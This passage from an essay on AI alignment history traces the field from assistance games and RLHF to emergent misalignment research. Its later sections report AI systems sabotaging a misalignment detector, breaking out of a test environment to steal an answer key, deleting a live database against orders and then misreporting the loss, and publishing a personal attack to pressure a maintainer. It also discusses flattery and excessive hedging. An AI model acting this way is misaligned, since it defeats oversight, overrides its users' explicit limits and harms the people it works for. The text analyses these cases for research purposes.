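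In one example, a cook wants soup but the robot expects her to make salad. Both recipes use tomatoes and bread, but only the salad needs spinach. At one point she waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that expects her to give hints infers from this that she wants soup, but a robot that assumes she is acting as if it already knew the recipe does not.

Fisac and colleagues then compared the two robots in games with four possible recipes. When the cook usually chose well but sometimes slipped, the robot that looked for hints made the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for the other. With a perfectly rational cook the figures were 100% and 71%, and with a very erratic one they were 29% and 24%. The method helps most when the cook is fairly sensible.

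All these figures come from calculations with a simulated cook. Fisac and colleagues wrote that they had shown value alignment to be possible "not just in theory, but also in practice", which somewhat overstates the result of an experiment with no participants. They also assumed that the cook can't or won't tell the robot what she is making, although most people would simply tell it.

Their paper gives one of the clearest accounts of how the two framings might fit together. It calls the short-term challenge of helping users and the long-term challenge of keeping advanced AI beneficial "inherently coupled", and predicts that progress on the first will inform solutions to the second. This is plausible for the part of the long-term problem that concerns misunderstanding. But the robot in the cooking experiment can do nothing worse than make the wrong lunch, so the experiment can't test the prediction.

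Fisac and a colleague at Princeton later developed the idea of reading hints. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. The person wants a shape whose next block has to go on the side. The robot assigns this shape a probability of only 30%, and assigns 70% to another shape, whose next block could go on the side or on top.

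She puts a block on the side. A robot that doesn't consider hints reasons that she would always do this if she wanted the first shape, and half the time if she wanted the second. Its belief in the first shape rises from 30% to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46%, so it still builds the second. In this setup, if the robot's initial belief in the first shape is below one third, nothing she does with her block will get it to build that shape. A robot that expects hints reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top to make herself clear, so it infers from this one move that she wants the first.

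Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the first robot "incorrigible". Soares and colleagues had used related terms for agents that resist being altered or shut down, whereas this robot is simply too confident to respond to hints. Both faults leave a person unable to change what the machine will do. But teaching a robot to read hints about blocks doesn't give it a reason to protect its off switch.

### From recipes to whole houses

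For years, assistance games remained very small because the calculations were so difficult. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) note in *AssistanceZero* that earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals, while theirs had about 10⁴⁰⁰. In their experiment, an assistant that could not see the plan helped build a house in a version of the block-building video game Minecraft.

Their method trains a neural network to predict what the person will do and which blocks belong in the house, then searches ahead before choosing an action. A simulated builder working alone finished 71% of a house with 200 block placements and removals. The builder and the assistant together finished 80%, and the builder needed 158 actions. A standard learning method gave almost no help, because its early guesses were usually wrong and it learned to build little or nothing.

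Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the assistant with human players, who needed significantly fewer actions with its help and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. It had also learned to take corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Every mistake in this game loses one point and takes one action to undo, so the assistant can guess with little risk.

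A robot can learn what someone wants much faster through language. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes an assistant that estimates a person's goal from her instructions and actions. It then acts to reduce the expected cost of reaching that goal, even if the goal is still uncertain.

Large language models, trained on enormous amounts of text, also bring general knowledge about what people want. Russell predicted something like this in 2016, when he wrote that machines could learn human values from written and filmed records as well as by watching people. A robot run by such a model probably doesn't need a demonstration to learn that it shouldn't cook a cat for dinner, but its maker needs to know whether it will apply that knowledge when it acts.

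In 2025, Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind released the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of tests for models that control robots. It is named after Isaac Asimov, whose First Law of Robotics gave Weld and Etzioni's paper its title. The researchers generated undesirable situations from real scenes and hospital injury reports, and compared the models' judgements with people's. They also gave the models written rules of conduct, called constitutions. With the best rules, the models agreed with people 84.3% of the time.

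The best combination still disagreed with people in roughly one case in six. The benchmark tests whether a model can recognise that something is dangerous or unwelcome, which is a different skill from working out what a particular person wants. A robot could also pass the benchmark and still cause an accident by, for example, dropping a knife. Still, hospital reports are a better guide to household accidents than a researcher's imagination, and they include hazards that nobody would think to mention in an instruction.

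### What a game for two leaves out

Comparing Fern and colleagues' research with the off-switch game suggests what the catastrophic framing contributed. In both models, an assistant tries to help a user reach her goal without knowing what it is. Fern and colleagues, who were thinking about desktop assistants and smart homes, asked how many actions the assistant could save her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who cited Turing, Omohundro, and Soares and colleagues, asked whether the robot would let her switch it off. The two groups had much the same mathematics available, so their different worries probably explain their different questions.

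But the household setting also influenced the answer by suggesting one owner who knows what she wants and a robot that only needs to find out. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* leaves groups of people with competing objectives to future research. Russell acknowledged in *Scientific American* that robots would have to handle conflicts among people, and that some people are "just plain evil" and deserve no help. The two-player game has no rule for either case. If one member of a household wants the window open and another wants it shut, the robot can learn both preferences perfectly and still have no way to choose between them.

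Researchers have begun to relax the assumptions that a person's wishes are fixed and that she acts on them sensibly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets her preferences change from round to round. *More Than Irrational* (2025) considers users with biased beliefs, and its assistant can suggest an action, remind the user of something or do nothing. In the earlier *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), the robot knows the rewards and the person has to learn them, which reverses the usual roles. This makes sense when the robot knows more about the task, but it doesn't help the robot find out what the person values.

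Hadfield-Menell pointed out to Filan that people need effort to work out what they want. Even an ideal robot would therefore stop asking before it knew everything, because answering would eventually take the person more effort than the answers were worth. He suspected that much of the worry about existential risk comes from a sense that people can supply only a limited amount of this information.

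The most important omission, from the catastrophic point of view, is the robot's motive. An assistance game gives the robot the person's reward by definition, so the two can differ only in what they know about it. The model therefore can't include the shopping assistant that cares nothing for its owner. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports that MIRI doubted that anyone knew how to make a superintelligence play such a game, or would set it up correctly if they did. Inverse reinforcement learning had worked for flying a model helicopter, where researchers already had a model of flight with only a few unknown numbers to fill in, but nobody has a comparable model of what people value.

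Hadfield-Menell expected assistance games to help with existential risk through their benefits for ordinary systems, which were moving out of laboratories where a failed experiment could do little more than break some hardware. But he said that designing a current system as the solution to an assistance game "will not meaningfully reduce x-risk on its own", because existing methods couldn't keep track of enough uncertainty about what people want. He regarded the games mainly as a way to analyse how people give goals to machines and what can go wrong.

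## How did alignment become part of building chat assistants?

Amodei and colleagues described several other ways the robot that knocks over the vase could go wrong. They used the robot to introduce five research problems and, for each, suggested experiments that machine learning researchers could start immediately.

| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | A suggested experiment |
|---|---|---|
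| Side effects | Break a vase because that route is faster | Move a block past randomly placed vases, with no instruction to avoid them |
| Reward hacking (scoring well in a way the designer didn't intend) | Close its eyes, if it earns reward for seeing no mess | Simulated worlds where an agent can distort its own perception |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that is expensive to check) | Throw out a stray phone with the sweet wrappers, because it can't ask about every object | Learn Atari video games while seeing the score only occasionally |
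| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | A set of toy worlds whose dangers a careful agent could predict |
| Distributional shift (conditions unlike those in training) | Use factory cleaning materials in an office | A speech recogniser that can tell when it is probably wrong |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set superintelligence aside as too speculative, but it didn't dismiss the people who worried about it. It described MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as part of a "futurist community" that had so far done little with modern machine learning, and it expected practical experiments to help with both short-term and long-term risks. It treated small accidents as a concrete threat and larger ones as harder to gauge. Its discussion of reward hacking still included one rather catastrophic worry, that an agent whose reward depends on a person's reactions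 may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

The robot example was still in use in 2024, when *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* moved it from an office to a household to explain the risks of AI assistants. In this version, the robot blinds its own cameras, perhaps by knocking a towel over itself.

Researchers soon had a benchmark for side effects. The box-pushing puzzle in *AI Safety Gridworlds* deducts 5 points for a box left against a wall and 10 for one left in a corner, so researchers could compare methods by score. But someone had to decide in advance what counted as damage, which the owner of the vase couldn't do.

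Researchers turned the idea of scalable oversight into an algorithm. Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and colleagues had suggested training a model to predict an agent's reward, first on simple balancing tasks, then on Atari games, and eventually with people supplying the reward. Amodei and Christiano were soon working on almost exactly that.

### Teaching a backflip

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) began with the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. Nobody knows how to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of a robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula would often reward results that people don't want. They wrote in the same paragraph that this difficulty underlies the concerns of Bostrom and Russell, connecting the everyday framing to the catastrophic one.

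Their solution relied on the fact that people can often recognise a good performance they couldn't demonstrate. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of video clips lasting a second or two. They usually took 3 to 5 seconds to choose the better clip. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the agent practised to get the highest predicted score. The contractors kept judging new clips as the agent improved, which stopped it from exploiting weaknesses in the predictions.

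The agents learned most of the standard tasks with between 15 minutes and five hours of human feedback, without seeing the true score. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a suitable formula. On some tasks, human feedback worked better than the true score, possibly because people gave the agent more useful guidance along the way.

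Christiano and colleagues pointed out that their method could be seen as an assistance game in which the person can only state preferences. The system used a crude measure of its own uncertainty to choose which clips to show, which made the results worse on some tasks. But the agent itself just maximises the predicted score, so it lacks what made the off-switch game attractive, a reason to wait for a person's permission.

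*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added expert demonstrations to learning from human preferences. The resulting agents beat an imitation-only method in seven of nine games and outplayed people in two. The paper also reported cases of reward hacking, so progress on one of the cleaning robot's problems had produced new examples of another.

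### A frog in ancient Greece

OpenAI's researchers then applied this method, which became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to language models. They started with narrow tasks such as writing summaries.

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is a different skill from doing what someone asks. In one example, a user asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with more requests for stories, presumably because one request often follows another on a web page.

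Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT, which wrote the frog story. They did it in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 requests.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the answers they preferred.
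3. The imitating model answered new requests, the reward model scored its answers, and training adjusted it to raise those scores.

A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons between pairs. For each pair, the reward model's error, or loss, is

loss = −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the other answer),

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns the difference in scores into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives the frog story a score of 2 and the list of requests a score of 0. Since σ(2) is 0.88, it predicts an 88% chance that a contractor will prefer the story. If she does, the loss is −log 0.88, or 0.13. If she prefers the list, the loss is 2.13, and training changes the scores much more. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69 either way.

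The reward model can represent disagreement between people only as a smaller gap between scores. If 88 out of 100 contractors prefer the story, the gap with the lowest average loss is about 2. In the third step, that gap favours writing the story for everybody, including the other 12.

The third step also includes a penalty for drifting away from the imitating model. For each answer, training uses

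adjusted score = score − β × log(new probability of the answer ÷ its probability before this step).

Suppose the imitating model writes the story 10% of the time and the list 90% of the time. With β set to 0.5, training settles when the story's share reaches about 86%. Both answers then have an adjusted score of about 0.9, so further change gains nothing. With β set to 0.2, the story's share rises above 99.9%. Designers want some penalty because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those the contractors ranked. A model that moves too far from the imitating model may produce strange text that scores well but nobody likes.

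### What the contractors preferred

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and still did 71% of the time when the researchers put a few well-chosen examples before each request to improve GPT-3's answers. Training mattered more than size, as contractors preferred even an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

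InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time on tasks such as summarising a given text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It wrote about a quarter less toxic text when instructed to be respectful, but it was no less biased. The imitation and reinforcement steps for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models.

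OpenAI's researchers wanted InstructGPT to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", a goal they took from Amanda Askell and colleagues, who had proposed language assistants in 2021 as a testbed for alignment research. Only helpfulness was easy to measure, because they could ask contractors which answer they preferred. Measuring honesty would have meant comparing what the model wrote with what it believed, which they had no way to find out, so they measured whether its statements were true instead. For a while they asked contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, but they stopped because this took too much guesswork about how someone might use it.

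The three aims also conflict. Contractors prioritized helpfulness when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The resulting model usually did what the user asked even when doing so could cause harm, which Ouyang and colleagues called perhaps its greatest limitation.

The researchers were open about whose wishes the model served. About 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, supplied the judgements, following instructions the researchers had written. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The requests came largely from customers on a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees. The contractors had to guess what strangers meant by their requests, whereas the robot in the tea example could question the person who wanted the tea.

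### Why everyone else became interested

In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger writes that most AI researchers dismissed alignment as nonsense until GPT-3 changed their minds. GPT-3 could translate "apple" into French if the prompt began with a few other fruits and their translations, but it didn't simply follow instructions. Alignment techniques made it a product that people could use "without any cleverness", and by Krueger's account, alignment very quickly became central to the field.

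Krueger has also said that he was surprised by how few researchers came to the subject out of curiosity, given how many novel and fundamental questions it raises. He attributes the surge of interest after 2020 to practical usefulness, and remembers serious worry about extinction spreading among professors only in 2021 and 2022. This is one participant's memory, but he had no obvious motive to play down the role of that worry, since he had spent years trying to get colleagues to share it.

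Publication dates offer a partial check on Krueger's account. Ouyang and colleagues open with the unintended behaviours of language models and cite six works on them, one from 2020 and five from 2021. These dates fit Krueger's timing. His explanation fits less well, because much of the research they cite on the harms of language models deals with bias, leaks of private data and misinformation, which people can study out of concern for the public rather than for commercial reasons or out of concern about extinction. A reference list is also a small sample, and authors tend to cite recent work.

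The same paper lists earlier experiments, from 2016 onwards, that used human feedback to improve translation, dialogue and story writing. Researchers had evidently adopted the technique because it was useful, before most of them called it alignment. Ouyang and colleagues add in a note that companies commonly adjust models with human data to suit their own purposes. Counting papers with "alignment" in the title would therefore exaggerate the change, since some of the growth would come from renaming familiar work.

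Even a perfect count of papers would only show when interest grew. GPT-3 was useful, novel and alarming, so each explanation predicts more papers after 2020. The delay is better evidence for Krueger. RLHF worked on simulated robots in 2017, and the arguments about extinction were older still, but most of the field didn't take up alignment until there was something to sell. I find that fairly persuasive, although it may also have taken an impressive language model for fear to spread.

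### Was this progress on alignment?

Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, later defended his work on RLHF against members of the existential safety community who thought it had done more harm than good. He recalled that before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had little interest in the deeper ways such training might fail. He wanted to get the simple version working so that people could move on to harder versions, in which AI systems help people evaluate work that humans can't evaluate alone.

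His critics made several objections:

- RLHF makes AI more profitable, which brings dangerous systems closer.
- It hides problems. A model that no longer misbehaves visibly gives its developers less reason to look for a deeper solution.
- Companies needed it for their products and would have developed it anyway, so safety researchers should have worked on whatever it doesn't fix.

The first and third objections are in tension. If companies would have developed RLHF just as soon without help, safety researchers' work on it did little harm and little good. Christiano thought somebody would have developed it eventually, in which case both the harm and the benefit depend on how much the researchers sped it up.

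In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano and a critic tried to estimate how much ChatGPT and RLHF had sped up AI development. The critic believed that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment, and that RLHF accounted for at least half of its effect. Christiano found the $10 billion figure unreasonable until he learned that the critic was counting all AI investment, which the critic put at $200–500 billion a year. An increase of 2–5% seemed plausible to him. Christiano guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, human-level AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic guessed closer to 8 to 16 weeks. Neither had much evidence for these estimates, but they were closer together than the tone of the argument suggests.

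They disagreed more about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT. Christiano thought its success came mainly from a chat format that anyone could try and from progress that the public hadn't noticed. He said that imitating good conversations would have worked about as well. InstructGPT provides some evidence against that claim. Contractors preferred it to a same-sized version trained only by imitation about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were equally good. This doesn't show that customers would have rejected the imitation-trained version.

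The critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted some users in early 2023, as an example of what happens without RLHF. But the idea that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was another commenter's guess.

Whether RLHF counts as alignment depends partly on the definition. Under Christiano's definition, it counts to the extent that it gets a model to do things it could already do. Adding a few lines of examples to GPT-3's prompt raised its share of wins against InstructGPT from 15% to 29% without further training, which suggests that some of the gain from RLHF came from abilities the model already had.

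The same work can serve both alignment and product development. Ouyang and colleagues recommended RLHF both as good value for their customers and as a building block for controlling superhuman systems. They acknowledged that their work didn't directly address problems that arise only with such systems, but argued that working on real models gave them feedback about which methods work. Christiano accepted that progress on RLHF isn't automatically progress on alignment, and thought researchers should have to explain which important failure their work addresses. By that standard, the case for the early research depends on whether people went on to work on the harder problems it was meant to lead to.

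### From ratings to written values

By 2025, developers were combining human ratings with other kinds of training. They trained models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and wrote long documents describing how a model should behave, including Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec.

OpenAI published a major revision of the Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the revision was made because models are taking more consequential actions and so need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the revised Spec's core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision also drops most of the old rules about style.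 Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, noticed that it now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

Both framings of alignment appear in the new Spec. One new passage explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what a person wants, which is the problem of the tea and the ladder. The Japanese report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes another new principle, that the model should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop it. This is very close to what Soares and colleagues meant by corrigibility, a concern that began with imaginary superintelligences.

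Writing down a principle is easier than getting a system to follow it. Soares and colleagues already knew how they wanted an agent to treat its shutdown button, but struggled to give it a reason to behave that way. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI has said that its current models don't yet fully follow the new Spec and that it is exploring training methods to help them absorb its principles.

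OpenAI's ambitions have grown since InstructGPT. In 2022 its researchers said they had matched a model to the preferences of a particular group of people, not to "human values". In 2026 OpenAI described its revision of the Model Spec as part of its work on value alignment, and it wants models to understand and apply human values in unfamiliar situations. The Spec handles disagreement mainly by ranking whose instructions take priority. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. Bystanders give no instructions, so the Spec accounts for their interests only through values such as care and harm minimisation.

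The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the new version was much like the old one in philosophy and practice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't help with difficult cases. A difficult case might be a user who once told the model that she had stopped drinking and now asks which wine goes with lamb. She may be cooking for friends, or she may have started drinking again. Respecting her agency suggests just answering, while care might suggest asking a question first.

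### What a rater can see

Commercial interest has advanced work on some alignment problems much more than others, and instruction following gained the most. If a user asks for two paragraphs and gets five, a contractor or a customer can see the mistake immediately.

InstructGPT complied with most harmful requests, but Ouyang and colleagues expected that the same method could also teach a model to decline some of them. Companies had a strong reason to try. The critic in the debate with Christiano thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots had been that they tended to say controversial things. Refusing the right requests is harder than refusing many, because the same text can be harmful in one setting and useful in another. For example, an engineer may need samples of abusive language to build a filter that blocks it.

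RLHF can make flattery worse by amplifying contractors' slight preference for it. Suppose contractors choose a flattering answer over a plain one 60% of the time. The reward model then scores the flattering answer about 0.4 higher. If the imitating model gives each answer half the time and β is 0.2, training raises the flattering answer's share to about 88%.

Ouyang and colleagues saw a similar problem with caution. InstructGPT hedged a lot, and they suspected this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. Amodei and colleagues had worried that an agent might coerce the person who controls its reward, and flattery is a much milder way to influence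 that person.

Progress was slower on checking whether a model can be trusted. Krueger calls this "assurance" and thinks it may be much harder than alignment. He compares the training to giving a dog treats when it does the right trick. The owner learns that the dog will do the trick for a treat, but not what it will do when she leaves the room.

RLHF has the same limitation. If a model that tries to help people and a model that has only learned what contractors like give the same answers during training, they get the same scores, so the loss doesn't distinguish between them. This may not matter much for ordinary requests, since users can complain about bad answers and the developer can retrain the model, but it matters a great deal for a system that people can't correct afterwards.

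Better assurance is also hard to sell, because customers can't tell a trustworthy model from one that only seems trustworthy. Krueger expects that agents that guess what a user wants next and do it unprompted will become popular before anyone has solved the problem.

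## Do failures in ordinary tasks tell us about catastrophic ones?

A company can notice flattery, invented facts and excessive hedging in its product and try to train them away. Researchers disagree about how much that experience would help with a system whose mistakes nobody could reverse.

One position is that small and large failures share a structure, so researchers can test remedies on the small ones. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares this to medicine, where researchers give mice a disease to test treatments before people take them. The equivalent in AI is a "model organism", a simplified system with a particular fault, often one that researchers planted.

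The opposing position is that a fix may stop working once systems become more capable or hide what they are trying to do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than people. These models are often easy to catch because they write out their intentions or deceive people in obvious ways.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, accepted parts of both positions. They argued that a safety method for self-driving cars, which endanger individual lives, would reduce existential risk if it also worked for far more powerful systems. A method that worked only for today's systems "could yield a false sense of security". They considered finding out which methods generalise an important research problem in its own right. They also accepted everyday examples,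 and expected researchers to use them to explain most relevant work because they are concrete.

In *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications*, Paul Christiano worried that companies would use alignment to make extremely inoffensive systems, and that people annoyed by them would turn against alignment itself. Stephen Casper agreed in reply, but objected to the idea that existential safety work does not overlap with work on nearer problems. The two claims are compatible, because a chatbot that refuses too much could damage alignment's reputation and still be useful to study.

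### Bad code, then bad advice

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published an experiment that seemed to connect a small failure with much worse ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a narrow set of examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a program, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole and didn't mention it.

They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

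After GPT-4o was trained on bad code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. Some of the misaligned answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous advice. Training on 6,000 examples had a strong effect, while training on 500 had little. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a news release about the version of the study in *Nature*, reports that other leading models showed it too and that its mechanism was still unclear.

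The effect did not appear in two control experiments. In one, the model was trained on secure code. In the other, it was trained on the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. So the code alone didn't explain the change. Betley and colleagues suspected that the model had learned something about the intentions of an assistant that slips security holes into people's programs.

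This partly supports the first position. A fault in a routine task and much worse behaviour elsewhere had a common cause, which researchers could study with few resources. But the model only recommended enslaving humanity in a written answer to a philosophical question, and the experiment didn't test whether it would do anything to bring this about.

### How large is the effect?

Estimates of how often a model gives misaligned answers depend heavily on how the answers are scored. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, and the share rated misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but peculiar material. Training on unpopular tastes in art and music produced 5.9% misaligned answers, and training on scatological replies produced 4.5%. Training on almost anything strange may therefore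 weaken a model's safety training without giving it bad intentions. Fine-tuning can also make a model less competent, and a judge may mistake a poor answer for a malicious one.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried to separate these explanations. They fine-tuned eight openly available models on thirteen datasets, once for each of the 104 combinations, and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 test items. They left out items on the same subject as the training data, since a model trained to give bad medical advice will obviously give more of it. For each kind of misbehaviour they calculated

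shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before).

If a model deceives on 60% of the items before training and 77% afterwards, the shift is 0.17 ÷ 0.40, or about 0.43. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time.

The average shift ranged from 0.001 for one model to 0.565 for another. The most affected model had also lost almost seven percentage points on ability tests, which may account for part of its score. The least affected model has an unusual design, which may have limited the effect of the fine-tuning. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's original eight questions, though it did increase discrimination.

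Domingues and colleagues found no clear trend across model sizes that could be extrapolated to larger models. The shift was 0.217 for a model with 4 billion parameters, 0.079 for one with 31 billion, and 0.306 for one with 70 billion.

The effect also weakens as questions become less like the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal representations to measure how far 822 test questions were from the training examples. The farther away a question was, the less "evil" the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Changing only the format of the training data, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, reduced misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Models that were only told to play a villain did not become less "evil" with distance,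 so Li and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning gives a model an evil persona.

The way harmful text is presented can affect a model's answers even without training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this by putting eight pieces of risky financial advice in a model's prompt. When the advice was presented as examples of how an assistant had answered, 32.4% of the model's scored answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 0.7% when the same text was presented as documents.

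In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in one model with 14 billion parameters. Training on about 40 examples of sound financial advice realigned the model, which then resisted further bad training. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

Emergent misalignment is evidently real, but it occurs less consistently than the first reports suggested. It looks more like a learned behavior that spreads to similar situations than a change in the model's overall character.

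### Cures that moved the problem

A fault is harder to find when it appears only in some contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of preventing emergent misalignment, using the usual questions with and without a reminder of the training data.

| Training | Ordinary questions | Reminder | Misaligned answers with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
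| Recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient | 0% | The sea or fishing | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | Below 0.4% | A request to format the answer as Python code | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Close to 0% | The same request | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users had requested for teaching | Close to 0% | A note that the task is for a class | 7.1% |

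The last row is for GPT-4.1 and the others are for GPT-4o. The last row also qualifies one of Betley's controls, because the model that had seemed unaffected was misaligned in a particular setting. The third row is the most encouraging, since many good conversations removed nearly all of the problem.

Suppose a developer asks the model in the second row eight ordinary questions, 100 times each, and gets 800 acceptable answers. If the true rate of misaligned answers to those questions were 0.4%, this would happen only about 4% of the time, so the developer can reasonably conclude that the rate is lower. But that conclusion covers only questions like those eight, and a programmer who uses the same model may get a misaligned answer more than one time in five.

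This is the false security that Critch and Krueger warned about, and it arose without a superintelligence. The model had learned to behave differently in different settings, and the developer tested it in the wrong one. As far as anyone knows, the model wasn't hiding anything.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Companies don't deliberately train commercial models on poisonous recipes, but they do sometimes reward cheating by accident. In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of the effects. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks from the company's own training process that they knew the model could cheat on. Such cheating is a form of reward hacking, like the cleaning robot closing its eyes to avoid seeing a mess.

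The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. For instance, The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reported that when the model's task was to build a tool for detecting misalignment, it built a weak one. Further training with human feedback (RLHF) on chat-like requests stopped the misbehaviour in chat, but up to 70% of it remained when the model worked as an agent, taking actions over many steps.

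The researchers had more success when they told the model during training that cheating was allowed, which reduced the misaligned behaviour by 75% to 90%. They thought that the model had previously associated cheating with being a bad assistant, and that permission broke the association. Dubiński and colleagues tested similar "inoculation" prompts in smaller experiments and found that showing the model the prompt again could bring the bad behaviour back. In one comparison, this led GPT-4.1 to give misaligned answers 21.6% of the time, or 11.6% if it had trained on its own answers, which is closer to Anthropic's method.

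*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which misalignment rose when models began to cheat, but not in training runs where they never discovered cheating. As before, giving models permission to cheat prevented most of the harm. The researchers also used specially written documents to try to teach a model that cheating is compatible with being a good assistant. The model professed this belief even under adversarial questioning, but the belief didn't protect it from becoming misaligned.

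In 2026, Qi, Wright and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. They trained a model about the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 tasks from the company's production training that they knew the model could cheat on. In simulated security exercises, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems to steal an answer key. It had never made unauthorised attacks before this training.

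However, the model behaved well when there was no obvious grader to please. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the task. That differs from the 2025 result and from the machine in the paperclip story, which plans for the long term and resists correction. A model that will do anything for a score could still cause a disaster if the score depends on something important, but the experiment offers no evidence that such a model would pursue a lasting goal of its own.

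### A deleted database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. By his account, he had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission. It deleted the app's live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he couldn't get the data back, but he was able to restore it himself.

The loss resembles the one caused by the 1994 softbot that deleted a user's files to free disk space, except that Lemkin had effectively given his agent a standing order. Weld and Etzioni's planner would have checked each action against such an order before taking it. A language model only receives the order with the rest of its instructions, and may not follow it.

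Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. That was a good remedy, because it works whether an agent is careless, confused or malicious. It should work for more capable agents too, as long as they can't get around the barrier. We can't tell from the incident why the agent deleted the data. Lemkin asked it and got a confession, but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

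Routine work can also lead to behaviour that looks more deliberate. Anthropic (2026) reports that a volunteer maintainer of widely used software rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent, and that the agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The stakes were small, but writers on catastrophic risk have feared that AI systems would coerce people who stand in their way.

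### The exercises that weren't simulated

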